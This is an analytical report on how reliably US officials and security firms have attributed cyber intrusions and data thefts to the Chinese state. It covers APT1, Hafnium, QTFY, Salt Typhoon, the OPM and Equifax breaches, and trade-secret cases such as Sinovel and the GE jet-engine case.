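The order reflects how formally someone has tested a claim, not how much of it the public can check. Agencies from seven countries signed FBI, CISA and NSA's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an October advisory on hackers whom Integrity Technology Group enabled. That is stronger support than one country's signature, but it doesn't amount to seven separate investigations if most of the governments relied on evidence from one of them. A vendor report that publishes its evidence can be easier to check than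 a joint advisory.

### Mandiant and Unit 61398

In February 2013 the security vendor Mandiant published *APT1*, the first detailed public attribution of intrusions to a Chinese military unit. The report traced thefts from at least 141 organisations since 2006 to Unit 61398, a Shanghai-based part of the PLA's signals-intelligence department.

Mandiant had watched the group connect to its relay servers 1,905 times over two years. The connections came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, mostly in four large blocks registered in Shanghai. In 97 per cent of the sessions the operator's computer was set to a simplified Chinese keyboard. Mandiant then looked for an organisation that fitted this evidence. It found recruitment notices for Unit 61398 seeking people with computer security skills and good English, and an internal China Telecom memo about supplying the unit with fibre-optic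 lines. Some of the addresses led to Pudong, the Shanghai district where the unit had its headquarters.

The operators were also careless. Some logged in to Facebook and Twitter through their attack servers, because China blocks both sites. One put the name UglyGorilla in his malware, a name he had used in 2004 on a Chinese military forum, where he asked whether China had cyber troops.

The link to the building was the weakest part of Mandiant's case. About five million people lived in Pudong, and nobody had traced a connection to the unit's own network. Mandiant argued that the only alternative was a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers doing the unit's job just outside its gates. Jeffrey Carr, an American security consultant, objected that Mandiant had not seriously tested other explanations, such as another country's spies working through Chinese machines. His criticism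 of the method was fair, but his alternative would also have to account for UglyGorilla's years on Chinese forums.

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, whom prosecutors identified as UglyGorilla. So a second body with its own sources reached the same conclusion about the unit, though none of the five has stood trial.

### From the Exchange break-ins to Xu Zewei

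On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Hafnium was breaking into Exchange email servers through zero-days. It attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence, based on the group's victims and methods. Within days the security firm ESET had counted at least ten groups using the same flaws, including some that had started before Microsoft released a fix, so a hacked Exchange server was not proof that Hafnium had broken into it.

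In July 2021 the United States and its allies issued coordinated statements. The United States said with "a high degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with the MSS were responsible. The European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, and NATO acknowledged the conclusions of some of its members. News reports often described these statements as a single accusation by all of them.

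Italian police arrested Xu in Milan on 3 July 2025 at the request of the United States. The indictment, which the Justice Department unsealed five days later, also charges Zhang Yu, who remains at large. Prosecutors allege that on 30 January 2021 Xu told Zhang he had broken into a Texas university's network, and that on 28 February he reported his successes to an officer of the MSS's Shanghai bureau. The officer allegedly told him to get a list of other successful break-ins from a colleague. The hackers searched mailboxes at a law firm with a Washington office for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

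Prosecutors distinguish Xu's work from that of the other groups partly by the web shells he allegedly left behind, small programs that let an intruder control a server from a browser. The indictment describes them as specific to Hafnium at the time, which would link the servers to the group. Prosecutors depend on the messages to link the group to Xu, and Xu to the MSS, and the department has not explained how it got them.

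In the announcement, Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, also gave figures that were not in the charges. He said Hafnium had more than 60,000 American targets and more than 12,700 victims, or about one victim for every five targets. The FBI did not explain how it counted them.

After his extradition in April 2026, Xu pleaded not guilty to all charges, his American lawyer told TechCrunch (*Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*). Another lawyer had argued in Italy that the Americans had the wrong man, because Xu's surname is common and someone had stolen his phone in 2020. If the messages are genuine, the defence may well depend on who had the phone at the time.

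In October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for information on Zhang's whereabouts, according to *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026). Zhang is the director of another company, Shanghai Firetech. No verdict in Xu's case was public by then, so the allegation that the MSS directed the Exchange campaign rests on an indictment.

### QTFY: victims that became targets

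The Justice Department announced the seizure of QTFY's domains on 26 August 2026. It attributed the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company that allegedly sold hacking services to the MSS and the PLA. *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (Lakshmanan, 2026) quotes a sentence that lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and four other bodies among "the victims of QTFY computer intrusion activity". One headline the next day was CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026).

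Two days later the department changed "victims" to "targets". It explained that the FBI's affidavit "made clear that all were targeted but only some were compromised", as reported by Vicens and Satter (2026), in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*. The affidavit had been public from the start. So had FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the NSA and a unit of the American military's Cyber Command, with a timeline that marks eight of the group's efforts as unsuccessful. Together the two documents give this picture:

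| Organisation | What QTFY allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Attacked a remote-access server, August 2019 | Failed, because NASA had fixed the flaw |
| Federal Reserve, Justice Department | Used the same attack, August 2019 | The timeline gives none |
| Senate | Scanned for flaws, March 2026 | Failed |
| Energy Department | Scanned for flaws, May 2018; entered three national laboratories, September 2024 | Scan failed; laboratories breached |
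| Health and Human Services | Scanned for flaws, March 2020; entered one of its agencies, September 2024 | Scan failed; agency breached |
| National Institutes of Health | Entered through the same zero-days as at the laboratories, September 2024 | Breached |
| An American maker of security devices | Entered through the same zero-days, September 2024 | Breached |
| More than 300 organisations worldwide | Used a flaw in Check Point equipment, May 2024 | Data stolen |

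The FBI alleges that the group took data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors, banks and universities. These breaches are serious, but they attracted less attention than a failed scan of the Senate. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that being a target of state hackers is close to routine for a federal agency.

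The evidence of who was behind QTFY is fairly good but incomplete. Investigators traced addresses used against NASA to locations and email accounts in China, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. The name "qtfy100" appears in a Gmail address that received abuse complaints from two organisations under attack. The advisory also reports business ties with two MSS units, one of which had hired i-Soon in 2019.

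It also states that Chinese government staff in four places used the relay network themselves. This is an inference from user-agent strings, the text a program sends to identify itself to a website, with no explanation of how the strings distinguish an official from a contractor. The network had several customers, some outside the Chinese government, so an attack through it was not necessarily carried out by QTFY or the state. Lumen's findings support the FBI's account of the equipment, but Lumen had been working with the FBI for about a year, so its findings are not wholly independent confirmation.

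The advisory also has careless errors. It gives the same Chinese company name for three different organisations and lists an internet address as first seen in July 2027, which was nearly a year in the future. The errors do not affect the main findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the document very closely.

Prosecutors have charged no one, according to eSecurity Planet's *FBI Seizes Domains Behind China-Linked Hacking Operation* (2026). No defendant has therefore had a chance to challenge the sworn affidavit on which the case rests.

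### China's answer

China denies hacking other countries and describes itself as a major victim of hacking. China's defence ministry responded to Mandiant's report by saying that hackers steal and disguise internet addresses every day, so an address in Shanghai proves nothing. China can also cite a principle that the United States accepts. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries, including both, agreed that governments should substantiate such accusations, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government.

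In China's view, American accusations often fall short of that. They come from a rival, rest on intelligence that nobody else may see, and are backed by security firms that sell to the American government. The Iraq estimate shows that "high confidence" can be badly wrong, and the QTFY announcement shows that officials overstate what is in their own files.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting any single accusation, but they are much weaker against the whole record. Some of the best evidence, such as the i-Soon files, did not come from the US government, and Mandiant's case rested on more than addresses.

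China has made a more specific argument about Volt Typhoon. In three reports in 2024, its national virus response centre argued that American agencies had invented the state-sponsored group to win larger budgets and persuade Congress to renew Section 702, a surveillance law. It attributed the activity to Dark Power, a criminal ransomware gang. It also pointed to Marble, a CIA tool exposed by WikiLeaks in 2017 that disguises the text inside malware and has test samples in Chinese, among other languages. The motive is plausible, since Congress did renew the law in April 2024, and Marble does exist.

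The link to Dark Power, however, rests mainly on a few internet addresses that appeared in a security firm's report on the gang. China's defence ministry rejected this kind of evidence in 2013, and it is even weaker when relay networks are involved. A ransomware gang also has little reason to stay in a water company's network for years without demanding money. The evidence doesn't come only from the American government, since the manager of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, has publicly described finding Volt Typhoon in its network. The CIA could use Marble to hide who wrote its malware, but Volt Typhoon uses very little malware.

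The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions and had linked them to American support for Taiwan. This would be strong evidence if it were on the record, but it comes from unnamed people on the American side, who described the remarks as indirect.

China's accusations against the NSA deserve to be taken seriously. In 2022 China's national computer virus centre and the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused the agency of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. Their evidence is similar to Mandiant's. They reported that nearly all the activity fell within American office hours, that it stopped on American holidays, and that many of the 41 tools matched NSA software leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The match is weaker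 evidence than it looks, because anyone could use the tools after the leak, but the NSA does this kind of work and the university would be a natural target.

Later accusations have come with less evidence. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA officers as wanted for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, but disclosed little about how they had identified the three. That October the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into China's national time service. China's computer emergency team published technical details, which outsiders have not been able to match to independent records. On the ladder these accusations are official statements that no trial has tested. Even if all of them are true, they would show that both countries spy, but would not change the evidence against China.

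The complaint about withheld evidence is the hardest to dismiss. American agencies publish a lot. The QTFY advisory, for example, lists hundreds of addresses and file fingerprints. These help a company find intruders in its network but do little to prove who employs them. That proof often comes from interception, and the agencies have a good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether evidence is withheld because it is too valuable to publish or because it is too weak.

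A trial would make some of the evidence public. To convict Xu, prosecutors would have to show a jury the messages he allegedly sent to the MSS and let his lawyers challenge where those messages came from. American law lets a judge replace classified evidence with a summary, so the public still might not learn how the government got the messages.

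## What personal data and government records have been taken?

Xu's case is unusual because the defendant is in custody. In the largest thefts of personal data that American officials blame on China, the suspects are unnamed or out of reach. The grades in the table's last column apply only to the claim that the Chinese state was responsible, since nobody seriously disputes that the thefts happened.

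| Case | What the intruders took | People covered | How it came to light | Evidence of a Chinese state role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | Security-clearance files, personnel files, fingerprints | About 22 million | Staff noticed traffic to a strange domain | Officials' remarks |
| Anthem, 2014–15 | Names, Social Security numbers, employers, incomes | 78.8 million | An administrator saw a query running under his name | Officials' remarks; an indictment that alleges no state role |
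| Equifax, 2017 | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers | About 147 million | Staff renewed an expired certificate and saw odd traffic | Indictment of four PLA members |
| Marriott, 2014–18 | Guest details, passport numbers | Up to 383 million records | A security tool flagged a database query | Officials' remarks |
| Treasury, 2024 | Unclassified documents | No public count | A supplier warned the department | Official statement and sanctions; charges against Yin |
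| Salt Typhoon, found in 2024 | Call records, some calls and texts, wiretap requests | No full count | CISA saw the same intruders on government networks | Joint advisory from 13 countries |
| FBI surveillance records, 2026 | Phone numbers of people under surveillance | No public count | The FBI noticed abnormal activity | Press reports |

### Clearance files, insurance, credit and hotels

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the American government's personnel department, and in 2014 it also ran most of the background checks for security clearances. Applicants fill in a form of more than a hundred pages covering their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of psychiatric treatment. Intruders copied the records of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million other people, mostly their spouses and partners. They also took the personnel files of 4.2 million current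 and former federal employees, many of whom were in the first group too. OPM first said the intruders had 1.1 million people's fingerprints, then raised the figure to 5.6 million.

OPM had a chance to stop most of this. The government's computer emergency team warned it of an intruder in March 2014, and its staff watched the intruder for two months before shutting them out. By then a second intruder had logged in with a contractor's password and installed PlugX, the program that many Chinese groups share. The House Oversight Committee investigated and found that the second intruder took the clearance files that summer, the personnel files in December and the fingerprints in March 2015. Staff discovered this intrusion in April 2015, when they noticed a computer contacting opmsecurity.org, a domain that OPM did not own and that someone had registered under Captain America's real name, Steve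 Rogers.

In June 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the theft. That December, China's state news agency reported that the theft was an ordinary crime and that Chinese police had arrested the culprits, whom it didn't name. Neither government published its evidence. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, said he would not have thought twice about taking the equivalent Chinese files. His position fits the American view of espionage, which treats a government's own records as a legitimate target.

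The breach of Anthem, a health insurer, is harder to fit into that view. Intruders got in after an employee of a subsidiary opened a deceptive email in February 2014, and nobody noticed until January 2015. Anthem found no sign that they took medical records. American insurance regulators who investigated had medium confidence that the attacker was working for a foreign government, which they did not name. In 2019 a grand jury indicted Wang Fujie and an unidentified second man as members of a hacking group in China, but the indictment doesn't connect the group to the Chinese state.

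The case against the Chinese state is strongest for the breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that keeps files on most American adults. Equifax had failed to fix a publicly known flaw in the software behind its complaints website. Its device for inspecting encrypted traffic wasn't working either, because a certificate had expired months earlier. Staff noticed the intruders almost immediately after renewing the certificate in July 2017. In February 2020, US prosecutors announced charges against four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute. They alleged that the four ran about 9,000 queries on Equifax's databases and sent their traffic through 34 servers in nearly twenty countries. The charges include economic espionage because prosecutors counted Equifax's compiled data and database designs as trade secrets. China denied involvement, and none of the four has stood trial.

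Intruders were in the reservation system of the hotel company Starwood from 2014 until September 2018. Marriott, which bought Starwood in 2016, first said that up to 500 million guests were affected and later reduced this to at most 383 million records, some of them duplicates. The records included more than five million unencrypted passport numbers. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, blamed China on television in December 2018.

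Attorney General William Barr attributed all four thefts to China when he announced the Equifax charges. His statement deserves some weight because an attorney general can see intelligence that the public can't, but he produced evidence only for Equifax. The four figures also count many of the same people, so they can't simply be added together to check the FBI's claim about the share of American adults affected.

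### The Treasury

The intruders who reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust in December 2024 wanted working papers, like the Storm-0558 hackers who read State Department email in 2023. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that they got into more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files. It said they concentrated on staff who worked on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs, and reached the computer of the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen. Such files could tell Beijing which Chinese companies the department planned to sanction next. The Treasury said it knew of no classified material among them.

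When the department told Congress about the breach, it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. In January 2025 it sanctioned Yin Kecheng, the freelancer whom prosecutors also tie to the case, and described him as affiliated with the MSS. A sanction is an official statement with financial consequences, but it doesn't require a judge or jury.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

The earlier thefts showed people's lives at one point in time, while an intruder inside a telephone company can watch people's contacts change from day to day. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from thirteen countries signed, gives the fullest official account of how the Salt Typhoon intruders did this. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because the activity they describe only partly overlaps with the activity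 security firms give that name.

The intruders targeted the large routers that carry traffic across a provider's network. On a router they controlled, they added their own addresses to the list of those allowed to connect and opened extra ports, so they could return if someone closed one way in. They sometimes turned on a feature of some routers that sends a copy of passing traffic elsewhere, which engineers use to diagnose faults. They also built tunnels, which wrap one kind of traffic inside another, and used the private links between providers to move from one company's network to another. Some of these steps made their commands appear to come from the provider's own addresses.

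The agencies link the operations to several Chinese entities, including the companies Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. They say these companies supply units of the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. They don't say which unit asked for which intrusion, and they say they often don't know how the intruders first got in.

American officials have given only an outline of what was taken. Fortune (2024) reported that the intruders copied customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of "a limited number of individuals". Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said the number was probably fewer than a hundred. The targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, then campaigning for the White House. Neuberger also said that many of the people whose records were taken were in and around Washington,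 and that the intruders seemed to be working out whose phones were worth listening to.

The published figures have grown for two years, but they measure different things. At the start of December 2024, officials knew of eight American carriers that had been hacked and put the number of countries in the "low, couple dozen", according to Fortune (2024). A ninth carrier found the intruders in its network later that month, after the government had issued guidance on how to look for them. In August 2025, *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies* (Whittaker, 2025) attributed that figure to Brett Leatherman of the FBI and reported that the group had broken into companies in 80 countries. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) covered Leatherman's interviews the same day, but wrote that the group had "targeted" some 80 countries. It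 also reported that the FBI had told at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems. Such a warning does not necessarily mean that an organisation has been hacked, as the confusion over QTFY showed.

In the latest official estimate, from February 2026, Michael Machtinger, another FBI cyber official, said that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries and called the collection "indiscriminate", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He also said the threat was continuing. The best current figures are therefore at least 200 American companies and more than 80 countries. The best-documented victims are nine American carriers. Officials disagree on when the activity began. The advisory dates it to at least 2021, and Leatherman to at least 2019.

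CISA detected the group before anyone understood what it was after. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in January 2025 that her analysts had first seen the intruders on government networks, which helped investigators find the servers the group used. T-Mobile caught the intruders early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

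The government had also been warned. In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the break-ins, though that is hard to know. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old system that phone companies use to exchange calls and locations. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance but did not get in through it. Many of the flaws they used to get in had fixes that the companies had never installed.

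A House inquiry found a possible connection between Salt Typhoon and China's state-owned carriers. Three of them had kept equipment, data-centre space or network links in the United States despite federal restrictions, and one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is weak evidence against the carrier, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks and a carrier need not know what it is carrying.

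### Why lists of wiretaps matter

Salt Typhoon got into several of the systems that American telephone companies use to hold the government's wiretap requests. The companies keep these systems because a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires them to build networks that let them tap a customer's line when a court orders it. Many other countries have similar laws.

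A foreign intelligence service could learn more from those requests than from many of the calls themselves. If the FBI suspects that a man in Houston is working for the MSS, his number may be on the list. The MSS can look up its own agents' numbers without identifying everyone else on the list. It can then warn the agents it finds, or leave them in place and have them say things that mislead the FBI. A number's absence is less useful, because the FBI might be watching that person in some other way. No official has publicly said that China warned an agent after reading the lists, so this is an inference from what the access makes possible.

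In February 2026 someone got into similar records at the FBI. The system was unclassified and held data on who surveillance targets had called and who had called them, but not what was said. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), the intruders got in through a third party, and the breach exposed phone numbers of people under surveillance. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported that the system also contained personal details of people under investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. The FBI did not say who was responsible.

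Three more breaches followed that autumn. One was in the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police across the country use to look up warrants, fugitives and missing people (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). Another was at the Agriculture Department. The third was in a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, reported that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed that breach. Even a system for public information can hold revealing data if it records what analysts searched for, but officials have not said whether this one did.

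On 24 November investigators suspected China but had not confirmed its involvement, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Ten days later the New York Times reported that officials were "more confident" that China-affiliated hackers had carried out all three breaches. The hackers had apparently used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer for defending networks and that hackers have since adapted for attacks. None of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible, according to IANS's summary of the New York Times report, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). China's embassy called the accusations disinformation.

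The use of Artex does little to narrow the list of suspects. Microsoft says that both criminal and state-sponsored groups, including Salt Typhoon, have used it, and its code is publicly available. The officials may have better evidence, but they haven't published it. For now, the attribution rests on their anonymous judgement, and it is still unclear how serious the breaches were.

### What the data are good for

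Much of the data's value comes from combining files. A clearance form identifies someone who handles secrets and lists their relatives and foreign contacts. An analyst can use the person's Social Security number to find their credit file and see whether they are behind on their loans. Hotel bookings may show where they travel and with whom. Lin told Congress's commission that an intelligence service could combine such details into a "targeting package" used to surveil, coerce, recruit or impersonate the person. Barr made a similar point about the Equifax data in 2020. Both described what China could do with the data, but neither gave an example of it doing so.

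Intelligence officers are perhaps the easiest people to find this way. American spies abroad often pose as diplomats. OPM held records of real diplomats' background checks, but the CIA checked its own staff. A person listed as a diplomat at a US embassy but missing from OPM's files might therefore work for the CIA. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing because of this risk. The withdrawal shows that the agency took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that China had identified anyone.

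Fingerprints create a longer-lasting problem. An officer can get a new name and passport, but a border guard with a scanner and the OPM file could still match the officer's fingerprints to the old name. OPM said in 2015 that the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited, though it expected this to change. Some of the other data becomes less useful with time. A debt from 2017 is of little use to a recruiter today, but birth dates don't change and a person's relatives mostly stay the same.

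Call records are useful because they show who is in contact with whom, even if nobody listens to the calls. If two numbers never call each other but both call a third late at night, an analyst may want to know who owns the third. A reporter's records can expose a source. With enough records, an intelligence service can identify the people around a minister or general and then decide whose calls to intercept. Neuberger's description suggests that Salt Typhoon was doing this, so it is one of the better-supported uses. However, officials inferred the intruders' purpose from their behaviour.

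The most direct claim that China has used stolen records to catch spies comes from a 2020 Foreign Policy article by the journalist Zach Dorfman. Former American officials told him that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers when they arrived in Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as they had passed through passport control. CIA officials thought stolen travel, health and personnel data were the likely explanation. Hackers did not take the OPM clearance files until the summer of 2014, so those files cannot explain the earliest cases. Earlier thefts could explain them, as could a human source or poor CIA tradecraft. Dorfman's sources were unnamed, and no court has examined the claim.

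However, a court has established that the MSS wants this kind of information. In 2022 a jury in Chicago convicted Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student who had joined the US Army Reserve, of acting as an agent of China. Ji had used ordinary websites to buy background reports on eight people, all born in China or Taiwan and working in American science or technology. He sent the reports, in a file disguised as exam questions, to an MSS officer who was looking for possible recruits. Lin also points out that companies sell data on American service members, and researchers at Duke University bought some for as little as 12 cents a record. Stolen files cover more people and contain secrets that data brokers don't have, but China could get some of this information without hacking.

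There is good evidence that China collects such data, and one proven case of it looking for recruits in background records. The public evidence that it has used the stolen files themselves is mostly secondhand.

### Why the missing data matter

Criminals who steal millions of Social Security numbers usually want to sell them or use them to take out loans. Investigators have watched criminal forums for years without finding a convincing sale of the OPM, Anthem, Equifax or Marriott records. People often cite this as a reason to think a state took the records.

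The argument has some force because stolen data lose value as people cancel cards and freeze their credit, so a thief who wants money has reason to sell quickly. Larger collections are also harder to sell without a buyer boasting or passing samples around. When the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's job site in September 2026, it claimed responsibility within days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* that the data revealed which analysts work on China, Russia or electronic surveillance. Any intelligence service that can get a copy can now learn this without hacking the FBI itself.

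But investigators see only part of the criminal market, and can't easily tell where a given record came from. So many companies have lost Americans' names and Social Security numbers that a seller's list could include Equifax data without anyone recognising it. Prosecutors had this problem in 2018, when they said two people had taken out fraudulent loans with identities from the OPM breach, then backed away from linking the identities to the breach. The i-Soon files also show that some contractors sell privately to Chinese police, so a hacker who stole data for money might never advertise it.

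The absence of sales is therefore moderate evidence against an ordinary criminal gang and weaker evidence for a state. It hardly helps identify which state, because Russia's intelligence services would have no more reason than China's to sell clearance files. It adds a little to the detailed indictment in the Equifax case. The case that China was behind the Marriott breach relies on it much more, and it is probably too weak to justify that reliance.

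### The thirteen consulting websites

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized thirteen websites of fake consulting firms, such as Centrik Global Consulting and Gulf Peace Foundation. According to the FBI's affidavit, the people behind them had advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork and other hiring sites since November 2023, hoping to attract Americans with access to sensitive information. The firms' supposed employees were either invented people with AI-generated photographs or real people whose identities had been stolen.

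Recruiters would ask an applicant for a research report on a subject that interested the Chinese government, and pay rather well for it. They then pressed for "exclusive" or "insider" information. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the work look respectable, and the money came from abroad, either through accounts in false names or in cryptocurrency. Starting with a harmless report lets a recruiter find out who needs money and who asks few questions. By the time an applicant realises what the client wants, they have already taken payment and may be afraid to report it.

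The method has worked before. In 2017 a supposed headhunter used LinkedIn to contact Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage. Mallory sold secrets to Chinese intelligence, and a jury convicted him in 2018.

The affidavit alleges bribery, identity theft and money laundering, and is evidence that a scheme existed. The evidence of a link to Beijing is weaker. The department calls the organisers "suspected Chinese agents" in its headline, while its officials refer to China's intelligence services without that qualification. The organisers denied that any foreign government was involved. Their choice of topics and targets makes that denial hard to believe, but other governments would want the same information, and the department did not publicly name an officer or agency that gave the orders.

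The announcement also contains no sign that the recruiters used stolen files. Advertising on public job sites seems a roundabout way to find cleared employees if the recruiters had OPM's list of them. They may have belonged to a different office from the hackers, or thought that a list more than ten years old was out of date. Advertising also identifies people who want the money, which a stolen file cannot do.

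## What has been taken from American companies?

Prosecutors identified Yanjun Xu as the MSS officer who handled Ji Chaoqun, the student convicted in Chicago. Xu was also trying to get jet-engine designs from American manufacturers. Companies have lost designs, source code, emails and passwords to people whom officials link to China. Investigators can often establish what left a company's network, and sometimes who took it. They have rarely shown in public that a Chinese competitor used it, because that competitor would hold most of the evidence.

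| Case | Material | Did a Chinese company use it? | What a court found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2009 | Intellectual property from Google, reportedly including source code | Not shown | No charges |
| Five PLA officers, 2006–14 | Reactor designs, costs, legal and trade strategy | Alleged benefit, not shown | Indictment only |
| Sinovel, 2011 | Source code for wind turbines | Yes | Jury convicted the company of trade secret theft |
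| Yanjun Xu, 2013–18 | Jet-engine designs, which he sought | Not shown | Jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage |
| Cloud Hopper, 2014–18 | Data belonging to IT suppliers' customers | Not shown | Indictment only |
| BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025 | Emails, passwords, source code | Not shown | None |
| F5, disclosed in 2025 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | Not shown | None |

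### Sinovel's wind turbines

The best-proven theft involved an insider and no hacking. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company now known as AMSC, sold control software and electronics to Sinovel, then China's largest maker of wind turbines. Two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to copy the source code, the human-readable form of the program. Customers normally get only a compiled version, which is hard to read or change. In March 2011 Karabasevic downloaded the code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. With it, Sinovel could adapt the software and install it without paying AMSC.

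Sinovel then put software built from the stolen code into several turbines in Massachusetts, where American investigators could examine it. A Wisconsin jury convicted the company of trade secret theft, conspiracy and wire fraud in January 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. The jury did not have to decide whether the Chinese government was involved.

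The U.S. Department of Justice says AMSC lost almost 700 jobs and its shareholders lost more than $1 billion because of Sinovel's scheme to steal its code. These losses include the effects of losing Sinovel as AMSC's biggest customer. Investors started selling in April 2011, when AMSC announced that Sinovel had stopped accepting deliveries, but AMSC didn't discover the theft until June. Prosecutors argued that the refused deliveries and the theft were connected, because Sinovel stole the code to avoid paying for more than $800 million of goods and services it had agreed to buy. The judge put AMSC's loss from the theft at over $550 million. Sinovel paid the maximum fine of $1.5 million and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the judge found.

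### Trade disputes and the five officers

The claim that the Chinese army has stolen information for Chinese companies rests largely on the May 2014 indictment of five officers from its Unit 61398, although only one of the 31 counts is for economic espionage. These were the Justice Department's first charges against state-sponsored hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*. The department named six victims: the nuclear company Westinghouse, American subsidiaries of the German solar manufacturer SolarWorld, the metal producers U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies and Alcoa, and the steelworkers' union.

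Most of the victims were doing business with Chinese companies or were in trade disputes with them. Westinghouse was building four reactors in China when the hackers allegedly took its specifications for pipes and pipe supports, along with emails about its negotiations with its state-owned Chinese partner. In 2012, while American officials were deciding whether Chinese companies had sold solar panels in the United States at unfairly low prices, the hackers allegedly copied SolarWorld's cash-flow figures, production costs and letters from its lawyers. A competitor could use the financial figures to work out how long SolarWorld could survive at a given price, and so how far to undercut it. Such information can be worth as much as a design, and a company can use it immediately without building anything.

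That also makes its use very hard to prove. According to the indictment, one state-owned steel company hired Unit 61398 to build a "secret" database of information about its industry, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the stolen files went into it. In 2016 U.S. Steel asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports from Chinese steelmakers, alleging that Baosteel, a state-owned competitor, had used a stolen recipe for high-strength steel. Baosteel denied this, and U.S. Steel withdrew that part of its complaint the next year, so the claim has never been tested.

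### Jet engines and Yanjun Xu

Yanjun Xu was a deputy division director in the MSS's Jiangsu bureau. He looked for engineers at Western aviation companies and had them invited to lecture in China, with their expenses paid. One worked in Cincinnati for GE Aviation, which makes engine fan blades from a light composite material that competitors had been unable to copy. The engineer spoke at a university in Nanjing in 2017 and received $3,500.

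The FBI and GE found out, and the engineer agreed to help them. Xu asked for technical details, then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, which he could have used to decide what to ask for next. He arranged to meet the engineer in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. Xu became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*.

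In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him on all four counts of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. The charges were for an attempt because the FBI controlled what the engineer sent him. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the judge sentenced him to 20 years and that an appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence. He served only a small part of the sentence because the United States sent him and Ji back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

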